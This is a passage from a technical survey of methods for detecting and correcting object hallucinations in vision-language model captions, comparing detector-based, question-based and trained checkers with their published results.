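Raising the threshold removes more real objects, and lowering it keeps more hallucinated ones. No threshold classifies every object correctly in this example, because the hallucinated fork scores higher than two real objects.

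RelCheck's results on POPE show the same trade-off. Before correction, LLaVA v1 answered "yes" to 98% of the questions about present objects and, the accuracy figures imply, to about 74% of those about absent objects in the adversarial version. After correction, these rates were about 80% and 17%. For absent objects picked at random, the rate of wrong "yes" answers was only about 4%. When Grounding DINO finds nothing, the answer becomes "no", which removes most of the wrong "yes" answers but also about a fifth of the correct ones.

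That trade is excellent for a generator that answers "yes" to nearly everything, but captions contain far fewer errors. About 138 of every 1,000 object mentions by LLaVA-1.5-7B are hallucinated. At RelCheck's adversarial rates, a checker would reject about 115 of these and about 176 of the 862 real ones. It would probably reject fewer real objects in practice, because POPE also includes questions about small background objects that a caption might never mention. Even so, a threshold that works well for one generator may make a better generator's captions worse.

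### Four wordings instead of one

Ren and colleagues designed Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification (SSAV) to get more evidence than a single score provides. They argue that if an object is present, differently worded queries should all match it reasonably strongly and in the same place. A false match is more likely to depend on one wording or to change location when the wording changes.

For each object, SSAV sends OWL-ViT four separate queries. For a spoon they are "spoon", "a photo of spoon", "an image containing spoon" and "spoon in the scene". The mean of the four top scores is the semantic score:

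$$S_{\text{sem}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4}{4}$$

The spatial score uses the top box from each query. SSAV treats the four boxes as points in a graph and links two of them if their intersection over union (IoU) is at least 0.5. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The largest connected group of boxes, $C$, is the best candidate for a single object, and SSAV calculates three quantities from it:

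- Persistence, $\rho$, is the share of the four boxes that belong to the group.
- Overlap, $u$, is the average IoU of all pairs of boxes in the group. If the group has only one box, SSAV sets $u$ to 0.25.
- Dominance, $d_j$, compares the top score for query $j$ with the runner-up score $s'_j$ for the same query. It is 0.5 when the two are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows.

The formulas are:

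$$d_j = \sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}(s_j) - \operatorname{logit}(s'_j)\big), \qquad S_{\text{spa}} = \rho \, u \, \bar{d}, \qquad S_{\text{ssav}} = \sqrt{S_{\text{sem}}\, S_{\text{spa}}}$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and $\bar{d}$ is the average dominance over the queries whose boxes are in the group. The last formula is a geometric mean, so a low value for either of its two terms lowers the result.

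The table uses invented numbers for the spoon and the fork. For "a photo of spoon", the top score is 0.42 and the runner-up is 0.10, which gives a dominance of 0.87. For "fork", the top score is 0.41 but the runner-up is 0.30, so dominance is 0.62.

| | Spoon (in the image) | Fork (not in the image) |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores for the four queries | 0.38, 0.42, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.41, 0.18, 0.15, 0.22 |
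| Semantic score | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Largest group of boxes | all four, around the spoon | two, around the spoon |
| Persistence | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Overlap | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Average dominance | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Spatial score | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| SSAV score | 0.54 | 0.21 |

With only the first query, the fork scores 0.41 and the spoon 0.38. SSAV ranks the spoon higher, and any threshold between 0.21 and 0.54 would keep the spoon and reject the fork.

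The example works because three of the four queries for "fork" match poorly. If OWL-ViT consistently mistook the spoon for a fork, all four boxes would land on the spoon and overlap closely. A semantic score of 0.33 and a spatial score of 0.70 would then give 0.48, almost as high as the real spoon's score. Checking whether four queries to the same model agree can reveal an inconsistent mistake, but it can't distinguish a consistent mistake from a correct detection.

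SSAV can also penalise real objects. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that when an image contains several objects of the same kind, different queries may pick out different ones. Suppose a second, identical spoon lay on the other side of the table and two queries picked out each spoon. Persistence would fall to 0.50 and dominance to about 0.50, because the second spoon would be a close runner-up. The SSAV score would drop from 0.54 to 0.29 even though the image contained more evidence of spoons. Small and partly hidden objects can cause similar problems.

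For captions, SSAV rejects every mention whose score falls below a fixed threshold, and simple editing rules then remove the rejected objects. For yes-or-no questions, it instead adjusts the generator's own preference for "yes" over "no":

$$m_{\text{ssav}} = m_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(S_{\text{ssav}} - \tau)$$

Here $m_{\text{base}}$ is the generator's internal score for "yes" minus its score for "no", $\tau$ is the level of evidence that favours neither answer, and $\lambda$ sets how much the evidence counts. This version needs access to the generator's internal scores, while the caption version needs only the image and the text.

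### What SSAV gains and what it loses

SSAV reduced hallucination in captions of 500 COCO images for all three generators that Ren and colleagues tested.

| Generator | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.40% → 32.80% | 13.82% → 8.22% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 60.00% → 36.00% | 17.32% → 10.14% |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 32.00% → 19.40% | 9.23% → 5.98% |

CHAIR doesn't count false removals, but other figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B allow a rough estimate. Ren and colleagues analysed 1,531 object claims from its captions, 1,158 about real objects and 373 about hallucinated ones. At its normal setting, SSAV rejects 464 claims. Even if these included all 373 hallucinations, the other 91 would be about real objects, which is about 8% of the 1,158. The true figure is probably higher, because 164 of the 500 corrected captions still contained a hallucination.

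The results on POPE are mixed. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy averaged over three datasets. The last two columns are approximate rates calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

| POPE version | Accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.33% → 88.54% | 90% → 80% | 9% → 3% |
| Popular | 84.76% → 86.57% | 91% → 80% | 21% → 7% |
| Adversarial | 79.91% → 83.08% | 91% → 80% | 31% → 14% |

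SSAV loses about ten points on present objects in every version. On the adversarial questions it gains about 17 points on absent objects, which more than makes up for the loss. With random sampling, the generator makes few mistakes about absent objects for SSAV to correct, so overall accuracy falls. Ren and colleagues also attribute the fall to real objects with weak visual support. The adversarial version probably better indicates how SSAV would handle the plausible objects that VLMs hallucinate in captions.

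The strength $\lambda$ behaves much like a threshold. On 3,000 adversarial questions from GQA, one of the three datasets, a strength of 2 corrected 240 answers and made 109 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 131, the largest in the test. At a strength of 5 the net gain was only 86, and the share of present objects that got a "yes" fell from 84.93% to 72.13%. Ren and colleagues used a strength of 3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 1 for mPLUG-Owl2 and 8 for MiniGPT-4, so users would probably need to tune this setting for a new generator.

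#### Which parts of SSAV matter

Ren and colleagues removed parts of SSAV to see what each one adds.

| Version | GQA adversarial accuracy | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 77.73% | 49.40% | 13.82% |
| One query | 80.20% | not reported | not reported |
| Mean score of four queries | 80.47% | 33.00% | 8.82% |
| Spatial score only | 81.23% | 32.80% | 8.84% |
| Full SSAV | 81.97% | 32.80% | 8.22% |

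A single ordinary query provides more than half of the improvement on GQA. Averaging four wordings adds only 0.27 points, and the spatial evidence adds more. In captions, the mean score alone achieves nearly all of the reduction in CHAIRs, and the full method mainly helps with CHAIRi. Deleting the same number of objects at random helps much less, so the choice of objects matters. But there is no caption result for a single query, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from SSAV's design and how much from using an object detector at all.

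How the scores are combined affects how well they separate real objects from hallucinated ones. Ren and colleagues measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. The geometric mean reached 84.61%. An ordinary average reached only 81.23%, because it lets a high score offset a low one. The harmonic mean and the lower of the two scores worked about as well as the geometric mean. Even with the best of these methods, the hallucinated object scores higher in about 15% of pairs, so any threshold will misclassify some objects.

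SSAV is also fairly fast. Checking the 500 captions took 6,276 calls to OWL-ViT, but OWL-ViT is small, and the whole process added only 0.37 seconds per image, 16% of the time LLaVA-1.5-7B took to write the captions.

### Finding a whole description in the image

An object detector checks "napkin" more easily than "the folded white napkin under the sandwich". *Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the whole description using backward visual grounding. Its model, VBackChecker, receives an image and a description and searches the image for the described object. If it finds the object, it produces a mask marking the object's pixels. If it doesn't, it rejects the description and gives a written reason, for example that the tree is on the left, not the right.

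VBackChecker combines a 7-billion-parameter VLM with a segmentation model. The VLM writes either a special "segment" marker or a special "reject" marker. If it writes "segment", the segmentation model uses the VLM's internal representation of that marker to draw the mask. The VLM is therefore trained to reject absent objects, whereas a pipeline with Grounding DINO has to infer absence from low scores.

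Earlier models of this kind could reject simple phrases but struggled with details. Guo and colleagues describe one, GSVA, that accepted "person in white" for a person in black near a white wall. To train VBackChecker, they had another VLM describe objects in detail and then write versions with a wrong attribute or an invented object. Their dataset has 300,000 correct descriptions, 100,000 of them with masks, and 500,000 incorrect ones.

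In a test on 3,000 descriptions that 18 VLMs had written and people had checked for hallucinations, VBackChecker accepted 60.9% of the correct descriptions and rejected 64.1% of the incorrect ones. Its overall accuracy was 62.5%. GPT-4o's was 68.3% when it had to explain its decision, though it rejected only 53.8% of the incorrect descriptions. GSVA accepted nearly everything. VBackChecker improves on GSVA, but a system that used it to delete descriptions would lose about four in ten correct ones.

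Guo and colleagues also report that VBackChecker scored 99.3%, 93.2% and 70.3% accuracy on random, popular and adversarial POPE questions. These figures don't look comparable with the usual POPE results. GSVA's larger version, which hardly ever rejected anything in the other test, scored 0.5% on random and 64.9% on adversarial questions. LLaVA-OneVision, which rejected about 99% of everything, scored 99.2% and 34.9%. On each set of questions, these two models' scores add up to almost 100%. This suggests that the random questions were nearly all about absent objects and the adversarial ones mostly about present objects, instead of half and half. If so, VBackChecker's 99.3% is barely better than always answering "no".

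The ablation is consistent with this. Without the special training data, the model scored 86.3% on random questions and 80.3% on adversarial ones. Training on detailed descriptions raised the random score and lowered the adversarial score, as expected if it made the model more willing to reject objects that are present.

Backward visual grounding can check an object together with its attributes and relations, and the mask shows a person what the model found. But it gives one verdict for the whole description, so the reviser has to use the explanation to identify which part is wrong. If the napkin is real but blue, VBackChecker should reject "the folded white napkin", and the reviser should change the colour and keep the napkin.

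### Scoring presence separately from location

SAM 3, the Meta model that Carion and colleagues introduced in November 2025, addresses the presence problem inside the object detector. It takes a short noun phrase and returns a box and a mask for each matching object. For each candidate box, a conventional detector has to decide two things at once, whether the object is in the image and whether it is in that box. Carion and colleagues argue that these tasks conflict, because recognising an object often requires context from the whole image, while locating it requires attention to one small area.

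SAM 3 therefore splits the score:

$$p(\text{box matches}) = p(\text{box matches} \mid \text{object present}) \times p(\text{object present})$$

A separate part of the model, the presence token, computes the second factor, the presence score, once for the whole image, and all boxes share it. The model learns to compute the local scores only from images that contain the object. Suppose the best box for "fork" lies on the spoon and has a local score of 0.85, but the presence score for "fork" is 0.10. The final score is then 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085. For "spoon", a box on the spoon might have the same local score and a presence score of 0.90, for a final score of about 0.77.

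A caption checker needs the presence score, and a correction system could use it instead of the highest box score. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026), which tests SAM 3 on aerial and satellite images, describes it as the probability that the object exists anywhere in the scene. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) describes it as the degree to which something is both present and possible to segment. The difference could matter for things without clear edges.

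Carion and colleagues test whether the model can tell if an object is present by correlating its yes-or-no decisions with the correct answers. The correlation is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for guessing. Adding the presence token raised it from 0.77 to 0.82, although boxes and masks became slightly less accurate on images that contained the object. Training data had a larger effect. Adding up to 30 "hard negatives" per image, which are plausible phrases for absent things, such as "fork" for an image with a spoon but no fork, raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.68.

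The SAM 3 paper's comparison with Grounding DINO shows that average precision can hide large differences between detectors. On COCO, Grounding DINO had an average precision of 45.7 and SAM 3 had 56.4. On the paper's own benchmark, which combines location with presence and includes many absent objects, Grounding DINO scored 3.4, SAM 3 55.7 and people 74.0. This gap probably overstates SAM 3's advantage, because its training data came from the same process as the benchmark, and because the benchmark ignores predictions with a confidence below 0.5, a stricter threshold than is usual for Grounding DINO.

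Even a separate presence score may not be the right probability for a caption. In the main human-checked part of SAM 3's training data, 88.5% of the pairs of images and phrases are negative, meaning that the object is absent. In captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, only 13.8% of mentions are. If SAM 3 learned its probabilities from exactly that mix, and if hallucinated objects were like its negative examples, a score of 0.5 would need this correction:

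$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.885}{0.115} \times \frac{0.862}{0.138} \approx 48$$

Odds of 48 to 1 mean a probability of about 98%, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove many objects that are almost certainly there. The two assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly, so the number is only a guide, but it is a good reason to set the threshold using real captions from the generator. SAM 3 also accepts only short noun phrases with one or two attributes and struggles with specialised categories such as types of aircraft.

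Carion and colleagues also replaced the presence score with the output of a fine-tuned VLM. The VLM took the image, the phrase and SAM 3's masks as input, and answered a multiple-choice question about whether the masks covered every matching object. The correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.86, compared with 0.94 for people.

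## Checking claims by asking questions about the image

A model that answers questions about images can check claims that an object detector can't, such as whether a handbag hangs on a chair or what a man at a table is doing. It can also double-check whether an object is there. Woodpecker uses BLIP-2 mainly to check attributes, while other systems do most of their checking by asking questions.

A language model splits the caption into single claims and turns each claim into a question. A VQA model or a second VLM answers the question from the image, and the system compares the answer with the caption. The table illustrates this with four claims from the invented caption and made-up answers.

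| Claim | Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a cup. | Is there a cup? | Yes | Cup kept |
| There is a fork. | Is there a fork? | Yes | Fork wrongly kept |
| There is a handbag. | Is there a handbag? | No | Handbag removed |
| The man is sitting. | What is the man doing? | Sitting at a table | Claim kept |

Splitting matters because a "no" to "Are there a spoon and a fork?" would not show which of the two is missing.

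*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) gives the prompts for a pipeline that puts the claim itself to the VLM. A language model splits the caption into propositions, so that "He is tall, thin, and pale" becomes three. The VLM receives the image and the words "True or False?" followed by one proposition. The system then reads the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the first word of the answer and computes a hallucination score:

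$$h = -\log\big(\max(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}},\ \epsilon)\big)$$

The method keeps a claim if its score $h$ is below a threshold. A claim about the cup scores 0.20 if the VLM assigns a probability of 0.90 to "True" and 0.08 to "False". A claim about the spoon with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.43 scores 2.12, so a strict threshold would reject it even though the VLM slightly favoured "True". If "False" is at least as likely as "True", the claim gets the highest possible score, which the small constant $\epsilon$ determines. A language model then removes the rejected claims from the caption. CapMAS, a system for detailed captions, also uses a language model and a VLM together to check captions.

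### How the wording changes the answer

"Is there a fork?" is the most direct way to check a fork mentioned in a caption, and the answer is easy to compare with the caption. But it is a leading question, and a checker with a strong bias towards "yes", like the original LLaVA, would almost always answer "yes", even when the image contains no fork.

The question "What is next to the cup?" doesn't mention a fork, so the answer "a spoon" is fairly good evidence that the generator mistook a spoon for a fork. The answer "a napkin" reveals little, because the spoon could be next to the cup as well. Open questions are therefore better at supporting a mention than at refuting one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Logical Closed Loop* that questions such as "What is red in the image?" tend to bring up only the most obvious object, so they ask for all the objects that fit. Accuracy on adversarial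 POPE questions fell when they went back to the simpler wording.

The question "Is the fork to the left or the right of the cup?" presupposes that the image contains a fork. A VQA model that answers "left" accepts that premise without checking it, and the pipeline may then record "The fork is to the left of the cup" as evidence. The obvious remedy is to ask first whether there is a fork and to drop the other questions about it if the answer is "no".

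A question can also presuppose how many objects there are. *Pelican* (Sahu, Sikka and Divakaran, 2024) gives the example of asking what colour the car is when the image shows several cars. True-or-false statements have the same weakness. If the reply to "The handbag hangs on a chair" is "False", there may be no handbag, or the handbag may be on the floor, and the two cases need different corrections.

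### One fact at a time

*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) checks "atomic facts", each of which covers a single object, attribute or relation. ChatGPT first removes the parts of an answer that interpret the image instead of describing it, then lists the facts in the rest. A VLM checks each fact against the image, and the score is the share of facts it classifies as supported by the image. FaithScore doesn't change the text, but a correction system could use the VLM's result for each fact.

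FaithScore's correlation with human ratings of hallucination was only moderate, at 0.48, but it was higher than that of older metrics. SPICE was the next best at 0.20, and CHAIR scored 0.17.

Jing and colleagues also tested the checkers on 1,380 facts that three annotators had labelled, taken from answers by LLaVA and InstructBLIP. LLaVA-1.5 judged 85.1% of them correctly, the larger of two BLIP-2 models 82.8%, and the original LLaVA 67.2%. These accuracies don't show how many hallucinations each checker wrongly accepted. On a similar set of questions, FaithScore rated about 84% of LLaVA's facts as true. With a mix like that, a checker could accept most hallucinations and still score high accuracy.

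### Linked questions and a choice of tools

FaithScore checks every fact separately, but some claims depend on others. If a caption describes a person riding a motorcycle and wearing a helmet, the question about the helmet has to be about that person and not someone else in the picture. Pelican links its sub-questions so that later ones can use earlier answers. GPT-4o breaks a claim into conditions such as "exists", "count" and "position", writes a question for each, and gives a name to any object that a later question needs. It then writes Python code to answer the questions in order, using an object detector, a VQA model and simple calculations on bounding boxes. Finally, GPT-4o uses all the evidence to judge the claim and rewrites it if necessary.

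Sahu and colleagues tested Pelican on MMHal-Bench and on the four parts of MME that Yin and colleagues used to test Woodpecker. MMHal-Bench has 96 open-ended questions, and GPT-4 judges the answers.

| Generator | Answers with hallucinations (MMHal-Bench) | MME total |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 74% → 50% | 248 → 611 |
| InstructBLIP | 66% → 51% | 444 → 627 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 65% → 51% | 409 → 578 |
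| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61% → 52% | 471 → 590 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 41% → 38% | 678 → 715 |

The improvement was smallest for LLaVA-1.6, from 41% to 38%, or about three answers out of 96. LLaVA-1.6 is both the strongest generator and the VQA model that Pelican uses. Its overall quality score dropped from 3.24 to 3.04 out of 6.

The links between questions seem to help. Without named objects, the position score for LLaVA-1.5 fell from 122 to 98. When Sahu and colleagues also stopped passing on earlier answers, the MME total fell from 576 to 485, mostly because the colour score dropped. Pelican took almost six minutes and cost $0.23 per MMHal-Bench question, though Sahu and colleagues had not optimised it. LLaVA-1.5 alone took about a second.

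*Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced UNIHD, which has a VLM, either GPT-4V or Gemini, choose the tools for checking each claim. The VLM writes queries for the tools it selects and "none" for the others. Grounding DINO looks for objects, a text reader finds writing in the image, and a web search checks outside facts. The VLM itself answers questions about attributes. It then re-examines the image alongside all the evidence, decides whether each claim is hallucinated, and gives a reason.

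To test this, Chen and colleagues built MHaluBench from 400 captions and answers by mPLUG, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and 220 examples of image generation. Three annotators labelled every claim. The table covers the captions and answers. The confirmation rates here are calculated from the published results and apply to all kinds of claims, not only mentions of objects.

| Checker | Confirmation rate | False confirmation rate |
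|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 89.5% | 57.9% |
| Gemini with two worked examples | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Gemini in UNIHD | 83.5% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4V alone | 76.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4V with two worked examples | 78.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4V in UNIHD | 77.7% | 14.7% |

UNIHD accepted fewer hallucinations than either VLM with worked examples, and rejected only slightly more true claims. But adding two worked examples to the prompt improved accuracy more than adding the tools did. The tools helped most with claims about text in the image and claims that depend on outside facts. They hardly helped with attributes, where the "tool" is the same VLM. Even the best version rejected more than one true claim in five. Like MME and POPE, this test has a much higher share of hallucinations (about 55% of the claims) than most captions do, so the best version's accuracy of 82% overstates how well it would work on most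 captions.

VisualFactChecker, the system in *Visual Fact Checker* (2024), checks proposed captions before it writes the final one. Two captioning models each describe the image. A language model then calls an object detector and a VQA model to check both descriptions, and combines the results into a single caption. Using two descriptions should improve coverage, since one captioning model may describe an object that the other missed.

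### Asking the generator itself

All of these systems can question a model other than the generator. LogicCheckGPT, by Wu and colleagues, always questions the generator itself. It uses GPT-3.5 to process the text, without access to the image.

| System | What answers questions about the image | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FaithScore | LLaVA-1.5 | None |
| UNIHD | GPT-4V or Gemini | Object detector, text reader, web search |
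| Pelican | LLaVA-1.6 | Object detectors |
| VisualFactChecker | A VQA model | Object detector |
| LogicCheckGPT | The generator | None |

Self-questioning needs no second vision model, and it works even if the generator is available only through a chat window. A short question may also be easier for a VLM than a long caption. In FaithScore's tests, 89.5% of InstructBLIP's facts passed the check when its answer mentioned one object, but only 66.2% when it mentioned ten. Jing and colleagues use this kind of result to argue that a VLM can check facts reliably even though it hallucinates in long answers. This evidence is only indirect, because long answers probably also mention smaller and less obvious objects.

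The objection to having the generator check its own caption is that it will make the same mistake twice. If it wrote "fork" because it can't tell this spoon from a fork, it may also answer yes to "Is there a fork?" The generator has already been wrong about every hallucinated object in the caption, so its usual accuracy on questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on questions about those objects. In Li and colleagues' comparison of captions and answers, InstructBLIP's answers always agreed with its captions, so asking it directly would have corrected nothing.

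#### How LogicCheckGPT gets around the direct question

LogicCheckGPT turns the presupposing question into a test. It says to the generator, "Could you please describe the fork in the image?" Suppose the generator replies that the fork is silver and lies next to the cup. GPT-3.5 extracts these attributes and hides the name of the object. The generator then has to list all the objects in the image that are silver, and all those next to the cup. If the fork is on a list, that question and its answer form a "closed loop". The score for an object $o$ is the share of its $n$ attributes that lead back to it:

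$$S(o) = \frac{\text{closed loops}}{n}$$

The idea is that the generator has to borrow or invent attributes for an object that isn't there, so those attributes are less likely to lead back to the object. If only one of the fork's five attributes leads back to it, the fork scores 0.2. That is below the threshold of 0.4 that Wu and colleagues use for LLaVA-1.5, so the system removes it. If four of the spoon's five attributes lead back to it, the spoon scores 0.8 and stays. But if the generator consistently misidentifies the spoon as a fork, it would list the fork each time, and the system would keep the hallucination. Checking the nine mentions in the invented caption would also take roughly 50 extra questions, with at least five attributes per object.

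The table shows accuracy on adversarial POPE questions. SelfCheckGPT also queries the generator, but only measures whether its answers to the same question are consistent. LURE is a separately trained reviser.

| Generator | Uncorrected | SelfCheckGPT | LURE | LogicCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.7% | 66.7% | 76.3% | 82.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.7% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.3% | 88.7% | 85.3% | 90.0% |
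| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.7% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 89.0% |

Surprisingly, mPLUG-Owl's answers to indirect questions were good enough to raise its accuracy to 82%, even though the uncorrected model answered "yes" to nearly everything. It must have had information about the image that the direct question did not bring out. So the objection is too strong if it means that a generator can never detect its own errors.

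This test had only 300 questions, and the gain for Qwen-VL-Chat amounts to seven of them. For LLaVA-1.5, the published figures imply that wrong "yes" answers about absent objects fell from 40 to 9 out of 150, while correct "yes" answers about present objects fell from 140 to 129. LogicCheckGPT therefore rejects some real objects along with the hallucinated ones, as the object detectors do. Wu and colleagues also used different thresholds for different generators, and letting GPT-3.5 write its own questions worked worse for most of the generators.

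#### Self-questioning against a separate checker

LogicCheckGPT outperforms LURE, but this doesn't show whether a generator should check its own output, because LURE rewrites text instead of answering questions and builds on MiniGPT-4, which is weaker than LLaVA-1.5 or Qwen-VL-Chat. A fairer comparison would be to ask the generator and a second VLM the same questions.

FaithScore comes close to testing whether a model is lenient when it checks its own answers. LLaVA correctly judged 67.3% of the facts taken from its own answers, while LLaVA-1.5 correctly judged 85.7% of them, so a better separate checker made a big difference. But LLaVA did no better on facts from InstructBLIP's answers, at 67.1%. It was a poor checker in general, and there is little sign that it was especially lenient with itself.

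Pelican provides another comparison. Sahu and colleagues replaced LLaVA-1.6 with LLaVA-1.5 as the VQA model, apparently while LLaVA-1.5 was also the generator.

| Version, with LLaVA-1.5 as generator | Answers with hallucinations | MME total |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61% | 471 |
| Pelican with LLaVA-1.5 answering | 55% | 581 |
| Pelican with LLaVA-1.6 answering | 52% | 590 |

Most of the improvement remained when the generator answered questions about its own output. But Pelican's object detectors supply much of the evidence, so this shows only that a generator can help check its own output. VOLCANO, a model trained to criticise and revise its own answers, did better than Pelican on MME's existence and colour questions and worse on count and position.

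A separate checker is also preferable, at least for comparing generators. When Jing and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 to score six VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 came first. When Chen and colleagues used UNIHD with GPT-4V to compare several VLMs, GPT-4V had the fewest hallucinations in most conditions. Both may have been the best models, but a checker that misses the same errors that the generator makes would produce the same ranking.

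### Newer VLMs as checkers

GPT-4V and the LLaVA models are old by 2026, and a stronger VLM should make a better checker, but there is little evidence so far. On MME's colour questions, Patil and colleagues' Woodpecker-style baseline with GPT-5.4-mini scored within the range that Woodpecker had reached with BLIP-2. This doesn't show that the newer model is no better, because the generators differed and there are only 60 colour questions.

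Checks on detailed descriptions have more room to improve, since GPT-4o accepted nearly half of the incorrect ones in Guo and colleagues' test. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) lists slow checking and dependence on external models among the remaining problems for systems that handle both image descriptions and image generation. *OmniHallu* (2026) introduces 10,000 human-verified samples for comparing claim-level checks across several kinds of media, which should make it easier to tell how much newer checkers help.

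### When the object detector and the VQA model disagree

Grounding DINO may return a box for "fork" while the VQA model answers that there is no fork. The simplest policy for such disagreements is a fixed rule, either keeping a mention only if both checkers accept it or removing it only if both reject it.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose the object detector accepts 85% of real objects and 30% of hallucinated ones, the VQA model accepts 90% and 20%, and their errors are independent. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 mentions, of which 138 are hallucinated, the same share as in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions.

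| Rule | Real objects removed | Hallucinations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector alone | 129 | 41 |
| VQA model alone | 86 | 28 |
| Keep only if both accept | 203 | 8 |
| Remove only if both reject | 13 | 61 |

Removing a mention only if both checkers reject it causes the fewest errors overall, because most mentions are of real objects. Someone looking for medicine might still prefer the stricter rule, since falsely reporting it could do more harm than failing to mention it. In practice, the two checkers will sometimes make the same mistake, so combining them will help less than it does in the table.

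A system can also use each checker for the questions it answers well. Pelican uses object detectors for existence and counting, and its prompt forbids using the VQA model to count. To check existence, it first looks for the object in the fixed vocabulary of YOLO, a conventional object detector. If the category is in that vocabulary and YOLO finds nothing, Pelican treats the object as absent. It uses Grounding DINO only for other categories, because Sahu and colleagues found that Grounding DINO often detects things that aren't there. This makes false confirmations less likely, but if YOLO misses a small object in its vocabulary, Pelican wrongly treats that object as absent.

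Asking a narrower question may resolve the conflict. For one of its benchmarks, Pelican asks the VQA model whether the object is inside the detected box. If the answer is a different object, Pelican can replace the original name. For the invented caption, Pelican would ask about the part of the table inside the "fork" box, and the answer "a spoon" would resolve and explain the disagreement.

Pelican and UNIHD both leave the remaining conflicts to a language model or VLM. In one of Pelican's examples, Grounding DINO detected a potted plant with 31% confidence, but the answer to the follow-up question was that there was no plant. GPT-4o followed the answer and correctly rejected the claim. Pelican instructs GPT-4o to prefer the evidence with higher confidence or to mention the contradiction. This guidance is unreliable because an object detector's score and a VQA model's "high" or "low" confidence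 are on different scales. Sahu and colleagues say that conflicting evidence still leads to wrong verdicts.

UNIHD's final judge, GPT-4V, receives the image, so it can check the evidence against it. But Chen and colleagues show one case where it accepted a tool's incorrect output and another where it kept its own incorrect judgment although the tool was right.

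## Training a model to detect hallucinations

The checkers in Woodpecker, SSAV and UNIHD are general-purpose vision models. A hallucination detector, by contrast, is trained only to find hallucinations, using captions with known errors. Its developers must decide how much text each label covers, where the labels come from and what form the output takes.

### How much text each label covers

For the invented caption of the man at the table, a label on the whole text would show only that it contains an error. Labels on its two clauses would do no better, because each clause contains one hallucination, so together the labels would also cover all seven real objects. Only labels on single words separate the hallucinated fork and handbag from the real objects.

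Datasets have moved towards labelling smaller units of text. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, compare their dataset with several earlier ones. HaELM, from 2023, has one label for each response, M-HalDetect has one for each segment of text, and HalLoc has one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The Labelled Illusion Dataset (LID), which Basak and colleagues use for aerial photographs, marks words or phrases.

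Labelling individual words requires a rule for which words an error includes. HalLoc marks only the name of an absent object, but if a caption gives a real napkin the wrong colour, it marks both "white" and "napkin". For a wrong relation, it marks both objects and the words that link them. A reviser that deleted every marked word would therefore remove a real napkin because of its colour. HalLoc also records the type of each error (object, attribute, relation or scene), so a reviser could delete an absent object but only reword a wrong colour.

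### Where the labels come from

M-HalDetect is an early human-labelled dataset of about 16,000 samples. Gunjal, Yin and Bas published it in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) and trained a classifier on it. According to *MetaToken*, the classifier builds on the VLM InstructBLIP and separates accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. Gunjal and colleagues also used it to choose among several candidate captions for an image. Choosing a caption avoids the risks of rewriting one, but it can't remove a hallucinated object that appears in every candidate.

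A stronger model can label training data much faster than people can, but a detector trained on those labels may learn the stronger model's mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' test, even GPT-4V with tools labeled some hallucinated claims as true and some true claims as hallucinated.

Another approach is to take a correct description and insert errors into it, so that the position of every error is known from the start. Park and colleagues built HalLoc this way, in four steps:

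1. They take a question about an image from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, and pair it with a plausible wrong answer.
2. GPT-4 looks for the place in a correct description of the same image where the answer belongs.
3. GPT-4 replaces the correct answer with the wrong one, or adds a phrase if the description doesn't contain an answer.
4. GPT-4 checks the result, with up to three attempts, and a program records the positions of the wrong words.

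The wrong answers imitate errors that VLMs make. Some give an object a property that belongs to another object in the image, such as "glass shelf" when the image has a glass window. Others name an object that often occurs with one in the image, such as a fork when there is a spoon. Park and colleagues also collected wrong answers from LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, and kept those that three other VLMs all judged unsupported by the image.

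This produced 155,953 samples, of which 39,237 are captions averaging 58 words. LID has 6,116. Inserting errors into captions is hard even for GPT-4. Only 57% of its attempts to insert an object and 30% of its attempts to insert a relation passed the checks. People then examined 100 samples from each of HalLoc's three parts and found that 91% of the inserted errors were in fact wrong. The other 9% would teach a model to reject things that are in the image.

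MetaToken, HaloProbe and Verifier-Guided Decoding, three systems that read the generator's internal signals, get their labels from CHAIR. These labels take almost no effort to produce for COCO photographs, and they mark the generator's own errors. However, CHAIR covers only 80 categories and makes mistakes, such as reading the colour orange as the fruit. A model trained on such labels could learn to reject mentions of the colour, and a test that also used CHAIR would score this as correct.

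### A class for each token

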